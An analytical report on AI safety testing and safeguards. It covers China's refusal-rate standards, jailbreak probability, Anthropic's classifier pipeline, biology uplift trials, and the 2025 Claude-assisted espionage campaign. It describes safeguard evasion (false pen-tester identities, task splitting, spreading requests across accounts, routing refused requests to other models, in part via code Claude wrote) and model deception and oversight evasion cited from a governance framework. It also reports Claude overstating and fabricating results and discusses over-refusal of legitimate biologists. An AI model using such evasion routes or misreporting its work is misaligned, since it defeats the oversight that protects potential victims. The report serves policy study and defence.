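The bank of questions that a model should answer is also largely political. It must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model therefore has to answer most questions about Chinese history rather than block them all, and the test of answers penalises content that harms the national image. Together, the two tests push models towards officially acceptable answers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown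 University, which translated both versions, says in its note to TC260-003 that such guidelines are "specific to the tightly censored Chinese internet."

This bank doesn't have to cover virology or network security, so a model could refuse legitimate questions from every biologist and security engineer and still stay below the 5% ceiling.

### What a 96% refusal rate means for a determined user

Suppose a model refuses 96% of the questions in the first bank, which is enough to pass. Someone who wants one harmful answer then tries 50 differently worded versions of a question. If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of success, the model has about a 13% chance (0.96^50) of refusing all 50, so the user has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. The user's chance reaches 50% by the 17th attempt. To keep it below 5% over 50 attempts, the model would have to refuse about 99.9% of the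 time.

In practice the attempts are not independent, because all 50 versions concern the same subject. A model that recognises it in one version will probably recognise it in many of the others. You can't tell from the average score how strong this effect is. The three imaginary models below all have an expected score of 96%.

| How the model behaves | Chance of an answer on the first attempt | Chance of at least one answer in 50 attempts |
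|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 4% chance of an answer on each attempt | 4% | 87% |
| Half the questions have an 8% chance on each attempt, and the rest have none | 4% | 49% |
| The model always answers 4% of the questions and never answers the rest | 4% | 4% |

Here the user picks a harmful question at random and keeps rewording it. Rewording doesn't help with the third model, which either answers the question the first time or never does. Real models probably fall somewhere between these cases.

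All three rows assume that the user learns nothing from earlier attempts. But a user can see which wordings fail and change approach, and someone who has found a jailbreak can often reuse it for other questions. The chance of success could then be well above 87% after far fewer than 50 attempts. The standard does not require the refusal bank to include disguised requests, so a model could pass without being tested on the methods a determined user would try.

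An average also doesn't show which questions the model answered. If 20 of the 500 questions in a bank promote terrorism, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass. The same would be true if a provider added 20 questions about nerve agents. A 4% failure rate may be tolerable for insulting stereotypes, where each bad answer does limited harm, but a single useful answer about a weapon could do a great deal of harm.

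The score still gives a rough idea of how a model responds to ordinary users who ask directly for prohibited content. A provider can also run the same questions before and after an update to check whether the update weakened the model's refusals.

Under TC260-003, providers are supposed to take measures such as suspending service when a user enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in one day, which partly limits repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of success, a user who makes five has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. The 2025 standard keeps the rule but lets each provider choose how many entries trigger it. Suspension works only if the provider detects the inputs, and a suspended user may be able to open another account.

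A test aimed at determined users could have skilled testers make a fixed number of attempts at each question, and the model would fail the question if any attempt succeeded. The test would also need a separate pass mark for each dangerous subject, so that good results on discrimination could not make up for bad ones on weapons. Such testing would take much more work than asking 300 questions once, which is a reason to reserve it for the most severe harms.

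### Newer rules on severe risks

Chinese officials have addressed weapons and loss of control mainly in a separate series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued each year since 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. That version also introduced a scheme for grading risks and kept the Communist Party's concern with "information content risks". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported.

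TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework covers malfunctions in much more detail than the refusal test does. It warns that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators or hide its abilities. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and others that broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores.

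The framework distinguishes cyberattackers who direct AI with plain-language instructions from AI agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. Refusal training could help only against the attackers. Version 3.0 has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, and it calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it "serves as a benchmark" regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. The authorities have also begun building a safety benchmark for large models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), which lists concerns including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented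 as fact).

Binding rules may come through legislation. China still has no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, promised in July 2026 to speed up work on one, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, repeated the promise and said the government would set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

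The agency wants developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). This resembles California's incident reporting more than the refusal test. Companies would get transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes", where they could try out new products under supervision. Wang did not announce a list of prohibited outputs or a pass mark for dangerous capabilities.

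### Arguments for and against a numerical rule

The main advantage of a numerical rule is that people can check whether a company has met it. China's targets are the same for every provider, so a company gains nothing by describing its safeguards vaguely, as it might in California. Regulators and independent assessors can run the test with their own questions. The rule is also easy to update, since new questions can go into the banks every month without a change in the law.

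One objection is that such a rule rewards passing the test more than being safe. A provider writes its own questions, so two companies with the same score may have faced tests of very different difficulty. The 2025 standard also sensibly suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require the provider to keep those questions out of the final test. A model could learn to refuse familiar wordings without getting better at recognising the underlying request. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping a secret set of questions and changing it often. They would also have to enforce the results, and CSET doubts how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

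The other objection is that the test serves censorship. This is clearly true of the Chinese version, whose first group of risks begins with subversion and ends with anything else the law prohibits. Better testing would make this problem worse, because a model that reliably refused everything on the list would also suppress political speech more reliably. Most of the objection would not apply if a government used the same method with a short, public list of questions about weapons and cyberattacks. But officials who can extend the list every month could easily add political speech, so a legislature that adopted the method would need to specify in law which subjects the list may cover.

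## Stronger safeguards against biological weapons help

A provider can pass China's refusal test without asking its model about weapons. Some American developers have gone much further on weapons, mostly voluntarily, and have concentrated on biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. In July OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for its user. Both companies added the safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the system could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither had established that it could.

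### If capability, then safeguards

Both companies were applying rules they had written in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not established that the model is sufficiently far below it. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it did not yet know whether the model needed the stricter safeguards, and that it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

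The provision for uncertainty makes a large difference. Suppose a good laboratory trial takes eight weeks and the company wants to release its model in two. A rule that required proof of danger would let the company release the model without a filter while the trial was still running. Under Anthropic's rule, the filter stays on until the evidence is reassuring. But reassuring evidence becomes harder to produce as models improve, so a temporary precaution may well become permanent.

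*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's stricter safeguards. The company's earlier models had refusal training and some protection against opportunistic theft of their weights. The new standard added filters to block help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state groups. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief forced to copy them slowly would probably be noticed before finishing.

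OpenAI's equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards for models that reach its "High" level of biological capability. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level, as a precaution.

Another reason to act early is that weapons filters take time to build. A researcher who helped run the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices estimates that recent filters took teams of engineers months (METR, 2026). A company that started only after a trial had found a danger would have to delay its model's release or go ahead without a tested filter. Early use also gives a company time to find and reduce wrongful refusals.

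Companies' 2026 frameworks contain the same kind of rule. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Amazon, reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All five companies tie release decisions to risk thresholds. The frameworks focus largely on non-experts, and on help that is substantial and reliable enough for someone to produce and use a weapon. But the companies define and test these things in considerably different ways, so two of them could follow nearly the same rule and reach opposite decisions about the same model. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

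### From the request to the account

Anthropic has published the most detail about its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It trains them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations about weapons. It designed the 2025 version to block a narrow class of information, especially extended help through the many stages of making a weapon, rather than single, commonly available facts such as the formula of a well-known poison.

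In the current design, a request passes through several checks:

1. While the model processes the conversation, a small program called a probe examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Because the model has to compute these anyway, the probe is cheap enough to run on all traffic.
2. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines it. This classifier judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the earlier version judged answers in isolation and could miss a harmful meaning that depended on context.
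3. If the classifier blocks the exchange, the user gets a refusal or, on Anthropic's newest models, often an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback.
4. Later, slower and stronger classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks. Investigators can then look at everything an account has done, ban it and trace related accounts.

The model's own training to refuse harmful requests applies throughout. Anthropic also pays outside researchers to attack the system, and uses the jailbreaks they find to generate new training examples. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed answers to most questions in a field, because someone could use one to get help with a whole project instead of a single question.

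Filtering the training data matters more for open-weight models, because the people who download them may not keep filters like these.

Much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question about nuclear weapons is secret, so Anthropic built a separate nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency contributed indicators of dangerous conversations, and Anthropic turned them into a classifier that could run on ordinary traffic. The classifier has to let through questions about power stations, nuclear medicine and arms control. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had sorted 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests. That figure combines missed dangers with false alarms, so it does not show how often the classifier would block a physics student's legitimate questions.

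### Wrongful refusals and computing cost

In automated tests, the first version of Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that this version needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of requests in real traffic. The new version described in the paper refuses 0.05%, and Anthropic says it needs only about 1% more computing. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, that would reduce refusals from 38,000 to 5,000. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and the researchers report strong protection.

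These refusal rates are averages over all requests, including those for recipes or help with spreadsheets. Suppose 1% of requests concern biology and nearly all the refusals fall among them. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that the filter blocks about 5% of biology requests, so a virologist could be refused every day even if the average user never noticed the filter.

The breadth of the filter matters at least as much as its accuracy. Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards broad when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that they would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, because it covers every restricted subject, not only biology, and a session can contain many requests. Anthropic later said that it started with a very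 broad biology filter so that it could offer the model while working on a more precise one. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by roughly 85%, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for the life sciences industry. If researchers asked similar questions before and after the update, Anthropic had come to consider most of the earlier fallbacks unnecessary.

### An example: ten malicious requests in a million

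When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests about biology, 10 of them malicious, and its filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. The filter would block about 5,000 legitimate requests and 9 or 10 malicious ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Answered |
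|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Legitimate | 999,990 | about 5,000 | about 995,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 530 is malicious, so the company can't treat a block as proof of bad intent. Banning everyone who triggered one would remove thousands of scientists and students to catch about ten people. Investigating each blocked request for five minutes would take more than 400 hours. It therefore helps a lot to follow a filter that uses little compute with a more careful one. If the second check cleared 90% of the wrongly blocked requests, about 500 would remain.

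The filter is also less secure than it looks. If its errors on the ten malicious requests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through.

A company could make the filter broader, so that it catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones. On average, this would stop fewer than one additional malicious request and wrongly block 45,000 more legitimate ones. That might be justified if a single answer could contribute to a pandemic, but not if it would only save a malicious user an afternoon of library research. The choice therefore depends on how much the model's help adds, which researchers try to measure with uplift trials.

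### What uplift trials have found

Developers' own trials were small at first. In Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, novices using the models did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the decision on Opus 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. With so few people, one unusually talented participant can change the result.

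Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult written and coding tasks. Some participants could use several leading AI models, and others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four task sets where a comparison was available.

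Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. But only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through the study, so this finding does not test the filters introduced with it well.

A much larger study, by Gupta and colleagues, found a smaller effect. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used only search engines, and another used an unreleased AI model from the start. A third wrote plans without the model, then revised them with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

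The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scoring range. Only radiological plans met these thresholds. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas, although experts judged the model's instruction expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The thresholds were strict, so a model could give some help without meeting them. Nobody tried to carry out a plan, and the scores for likely success are experts' estimates.

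Developers still run very small trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's new Beam model, and others used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The two groups' results did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but comparing the two models is weak evidence for this, since both could help much more than an internet search.

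*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial, a laboratory experiment by the research organisation Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Earlier laboratory studies, including *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten or fewer participants. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the developers' safety filters switched off.

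Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using harmless materials. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which supplies to choose. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which 4 of 77 participants in the AI group achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

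So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped modestly. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

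The results surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions. They had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Several then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely.

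### Why written answers and laboratory work give different pictures

AI models do very well on written questions about laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, cites a virology test on which the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. But the laboratory trial suggests that a novice with such a model cannot work like a virologist.

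Much of the difficulty for novices is knowing what to ask. Experts write the questions in these tests, with the right technical terms and relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which detail matters or recognise a wrong answer. In Active Site's trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and participants using AI ordered the correct ones no more often than the internet group.

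Laboratory work also involves skills that are hard to convey in text, such as handling samples without contaminating them or recognizing unhealthy cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

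Many participants may have used AI badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the quickest way to get advice. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have been enough.

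The laboratory trial is the better guide to what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but a poor guide to the worst case today. METR notes that four new leading models came out during the trial, and models have improved a great deal since. Real attackers might also have more time, more skill or better tools. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

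METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether written tests are still a good guide. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which the leading developers can afford, but it took four people more than a year of work. METR cautions that waiting for the next trial makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. Trials with expert teams would be harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. These trials may also matter more, because experts need less help to do something dangerous.

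### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

Trials show what people can do with a model but not whether anyone is trying to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research with possible weapons applications. Anthropic believes no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries and does not allege that any of the scientists intended harm.

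In May a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then set up the platform to send requests to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

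Another researcher spent several weeks planning work on a virus that could become more dangerous to people. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used weaker models. Anthropic judged that the weaker models provided mostly clerical help with data, study design and writing. The filters didn't prevent the research, but they probably reduced how much AI contributed to it.

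The other three cases went largely unblocked. In one, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The other two involved the computer-aided design of toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, but these cases involved original work by trained scientists. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague in official progress reports. That might suggest concealment, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to protect unpublished work.

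Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says the cases do not show that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's biological programmes, calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse, and considers the risks manageable. This seems somewhat generous, because the operator in the first case regained access quickly and Anthropic can only report the cases it noticed. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the filters work on the subjects they were built to cover.

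The cases also expose a weakness in the 2025 approach, which concentrated on novices. Anthropic says its models from that year were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, so it restricts a much wider range of biology on Fable 5.

### Refused biologists and trusted access

Wider restrictions mainly affect legitimate scientists. Biologists who have been refused complain that the filters react to the subject of a question and ignore its purpose, so vaccine research can be mistaken for weapons research. IntuitionLabs reports that Fable 5.1, a later version, still passed requests that Anthropic considered dual-use to an older model. This category included virology, toxicology and molecular design, which are large parts of modern medical research. Switching to an older model is less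 disruptive than refusing, but it denies these researchers the strongest model for the work where they may need it most.

Anthropic replies that no filter can solve this problem by reading requests alone. It argues that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. According to IntuitionLabs, the company has an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program for vetted researchers. Security specialists similarly have to choose between using restricted models and being vetted.

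In the example of a million requests, suppose vetted scientists had made 4,000 of the 5,000 that the filter wrongly blocked. Exempting them would leave 1,000 wrongful refusals and give the company room to use a stricter filter for everyone else. But a graduate student or a small company in a poorer country may never receive an invitation. They would keep the weaker model while established laboratories moved ahead.

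Vetting also depends on information that researchers may not want to give. Anthropic says it needs to verify users' institutions and retain some data to spot misuse. A company developing a drug may want its provider to keep no record of its questions, but the platform in the first of Anthropic's cases hid its customers' questions by using a service that kept no such record.

Working for a respected employer does not prove that a scientist's intent is harmless. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's cases worked at credible institutions or on state-supported programmes, and their credentials would probably have looked adequate. A trusted access programme therefore has to consider what an applicant's institution does with its research, as well as whether the applicant is really a scientist.

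## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

Help with cyberattacks is harder to filter than help with biological weapons, because much of what an attacker asks for is ordinary computing work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used its model Claude to break into organisations' networks, even though the company had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. The spies got Claude's help by lying about who they were and dividing the work into parts that looked harmless.

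### The campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

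The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside an automated system that assigned tasks to many copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each hacking campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to breaking into it, and decided which data to take.

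The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not define a unit of work. It inferred the share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. In one of its examples, the model worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, the person probably did a few percent of the work. But the person also decided whether to go ahead with the break-in, the most important decision.

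The difference could matter under California's SB 53, whose cyberattack clause applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight. Four to six approvals might well count as meaningful oversight, so even a much more destructive campaign run this way could fall outside the clause.

Claude's errors slowed the attackers. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is unintentional and will shrink as developers make models more reliable for legitimate users.

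### Why refusal failed

The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Many people say this truthfully, because companies often pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A model cannot check the claim from the conversation alone.

The attackers also split each operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and they hid the overall purpose from the model. Dividing the work removed most signs of malice, and the false identity explained any that remained.

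Stricter refusal training would also have blocked many genuine security testers and network administrators. Most of the information that would have exposed the attackers did not appear in any single request. Genuine testers have permission from the organisations they test, but these users were targeting about 30 organisations in several countries, none of which had hired them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes state-linked hackers who used a similar false identity with Google's Gemini, posing as security experts when they asked for help in finding weaknesses.

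Anthropic argues that it should keep releasing capable models despite such misuse because defenders need the same abilities. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this case. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on defenders adopting the models about as quickly as attackers do, and a spy agency can usually change its methods faster than a hospital can.

### Monitoring accounts over time

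Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Considering an account's requests together can reveal much more than judging each one alone. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary programmer to send each request in a series. One such request is very weak evidence. But if the requests are independent, 60 of them multiply the odds by 1.2^60, or about 56,000, and the chance that the account belongs to an attacker rises to about 85%. Requests within one project are not independent, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

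An attacker could defeat the monitoring by spreading the 60 requests evenly over ten accounts. By the same calculation, each account's odds would then rise only about threefold, to roughly 3 in 10,000. Attackers already do something like this, using automated systems that register accounts in bulk and switch between them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that other attackers use stolen customer credentials so that their activity appears to come from a legitimate business. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, so each provider may see only part of an operation.

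Even thousands of requests might not show whether a user is a professional security tester or an attacker. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic therefore uses a form of trusted access here too, sending some of the riskier dual-use work through a programme that verifies that users are defenders.

Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a standard catalogue of hacking techniques to compare the espionage campaign with other misuse of Claude. The campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of attackers they rated medium-risk. It differed in how the attackers linked the techniques into a largely automatic operation. A monitor that only counted suspicious kinds of request could have ranked the group far too low.

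Account-level monitoring gives users less privacy. Guru and colleagues scored each account on its activity across Anthropic's chatbot, its coding agent and the interface through which other software uses Claude. The score combined signs of the user's intent, the model's contribution and the possible harm, so an account could attract attention without any sign of bad intent, as when an inexperienced user creates a dangerous program by accident. Such scoring is a sensible way to notice attacks early, but as a result investigators may read the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. A security firm's conversations may also contain a list of its clients' unfixed vulnerabilities.

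Providers can reduce the intrusion by having software do the first check, restricting which employees may read flagged conversations and deleting old records after a fixed period. But a short retention period would help a patient attacker.

Regulators also need to consider who should be told about an attack. Over the ten days after it detected the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts, coordinated with the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". The public learned of the campaign about eight weeks after Anthropic detected it. Such a delay can be justified, because an early announcement might tip off the attackers. But "as appropriate" lets the company decide whom to notify, and a target that isn't warned may not know to look for an intruder.

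SB 53 was not yet in force and probably would not have changed this, because the known harm was far below its thresholds and the law does not require developers to notify victims. A legislature could require providers to warn any organisation they have good reason to believe was attacked using their models, with a limited delay if investigators ask for one.

### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's account. They most often complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that attackers leave behind, such as the addresses of computers they used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, explains that investigators usually publish such traces so that other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them. The US cybersecurity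 agency and its foreign partners had recently published traces from another Chinese campaign.

The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The complaint about the omission is fair, because Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences, and a description of the attackers' general approach is much less useful for that than a list of traces to search for.

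Researchers also questioned how autonomous the attack had been. Dan Tentler, a founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the 80–90% figure and wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that others argued that a few successes among dozens of targets undercut the claim.

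The argument from the success rate is fairly weak, because a model could do nearly all the work and still fail most of the time, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have broken into. There was also some evidence that automation on this scale was possible. CyberScoop reported that researchers at New York University had earlier built a similar system with a publicly available version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. This makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but does not show what happened in this campaign.

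Critics suspected Anthropic of overstating the attack, and it made at least one error in that direction. Its public summary first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

Jacob Klein of Anthropic responded to doubts about attribution by telling CyberScoop that he could not divulge all the evidence pointing to China. Investigators often have good reason to withhold evidence, since publishing everything would teach attackers how to avoid being caught. SC Media adds that independent confirmation can take time, because victims may want to finish their own investigations before speaking. But Klein's reply does little to settle how much of the work the model did. Anthropic could let an independent assessor examine the logs without publishing them. It also has an obvious interest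 in a story that makes its model look powerful and well guarded.

The company has since become somewhat more open. Its September 2026 misuse report includes indicators of compromise for several newer cases.

### AI in real attacks during 2026

A month before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers who used AI to speed up familiar methods without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Most evidence from 2026 still concerns speed and scale, but attackers now give AI more of the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that hackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By May it described their use of AI as "industrial scale". Anthropic says the 2025 campaign's largely automated method has spread to every class of attacker it investigates, including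 lone individuals.

Google's May report also describes the first case in which its analysts believe criminals used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way of attacking a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google worked with the maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. Its analysts inferred the use of AI partly from the style of the code, which had unusually thorough explanatory notes and an invented severity score. They do not believe the criminals used Gemini.

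Other interventions came later in an attack. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its September report, but in several, the attackers had already stolen data. A ban at that stage can only prevent further harm.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

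They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise, and it could explain much of it. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times as likely to catch the riskier accounts, while catching low-risk ones at the same rate as before, the share would have risen by this much even if attackers' behaviour had not changed. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have favoured the busiest ones. However, they report other signs of a real change, including more requests that make sense only if the user already has access to a victim's network.

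All company reports leave out attackers the company never noticed, and they usually leave out those who used another company's model. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as its most notable rather than typical. A company may want to show that it is vigilant or that its models are powerful, and it has less reason to publicise a case it handled badly.

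Government agencies can draw on victims' reports, whichever model the attackers used. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing attackers' goals much (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

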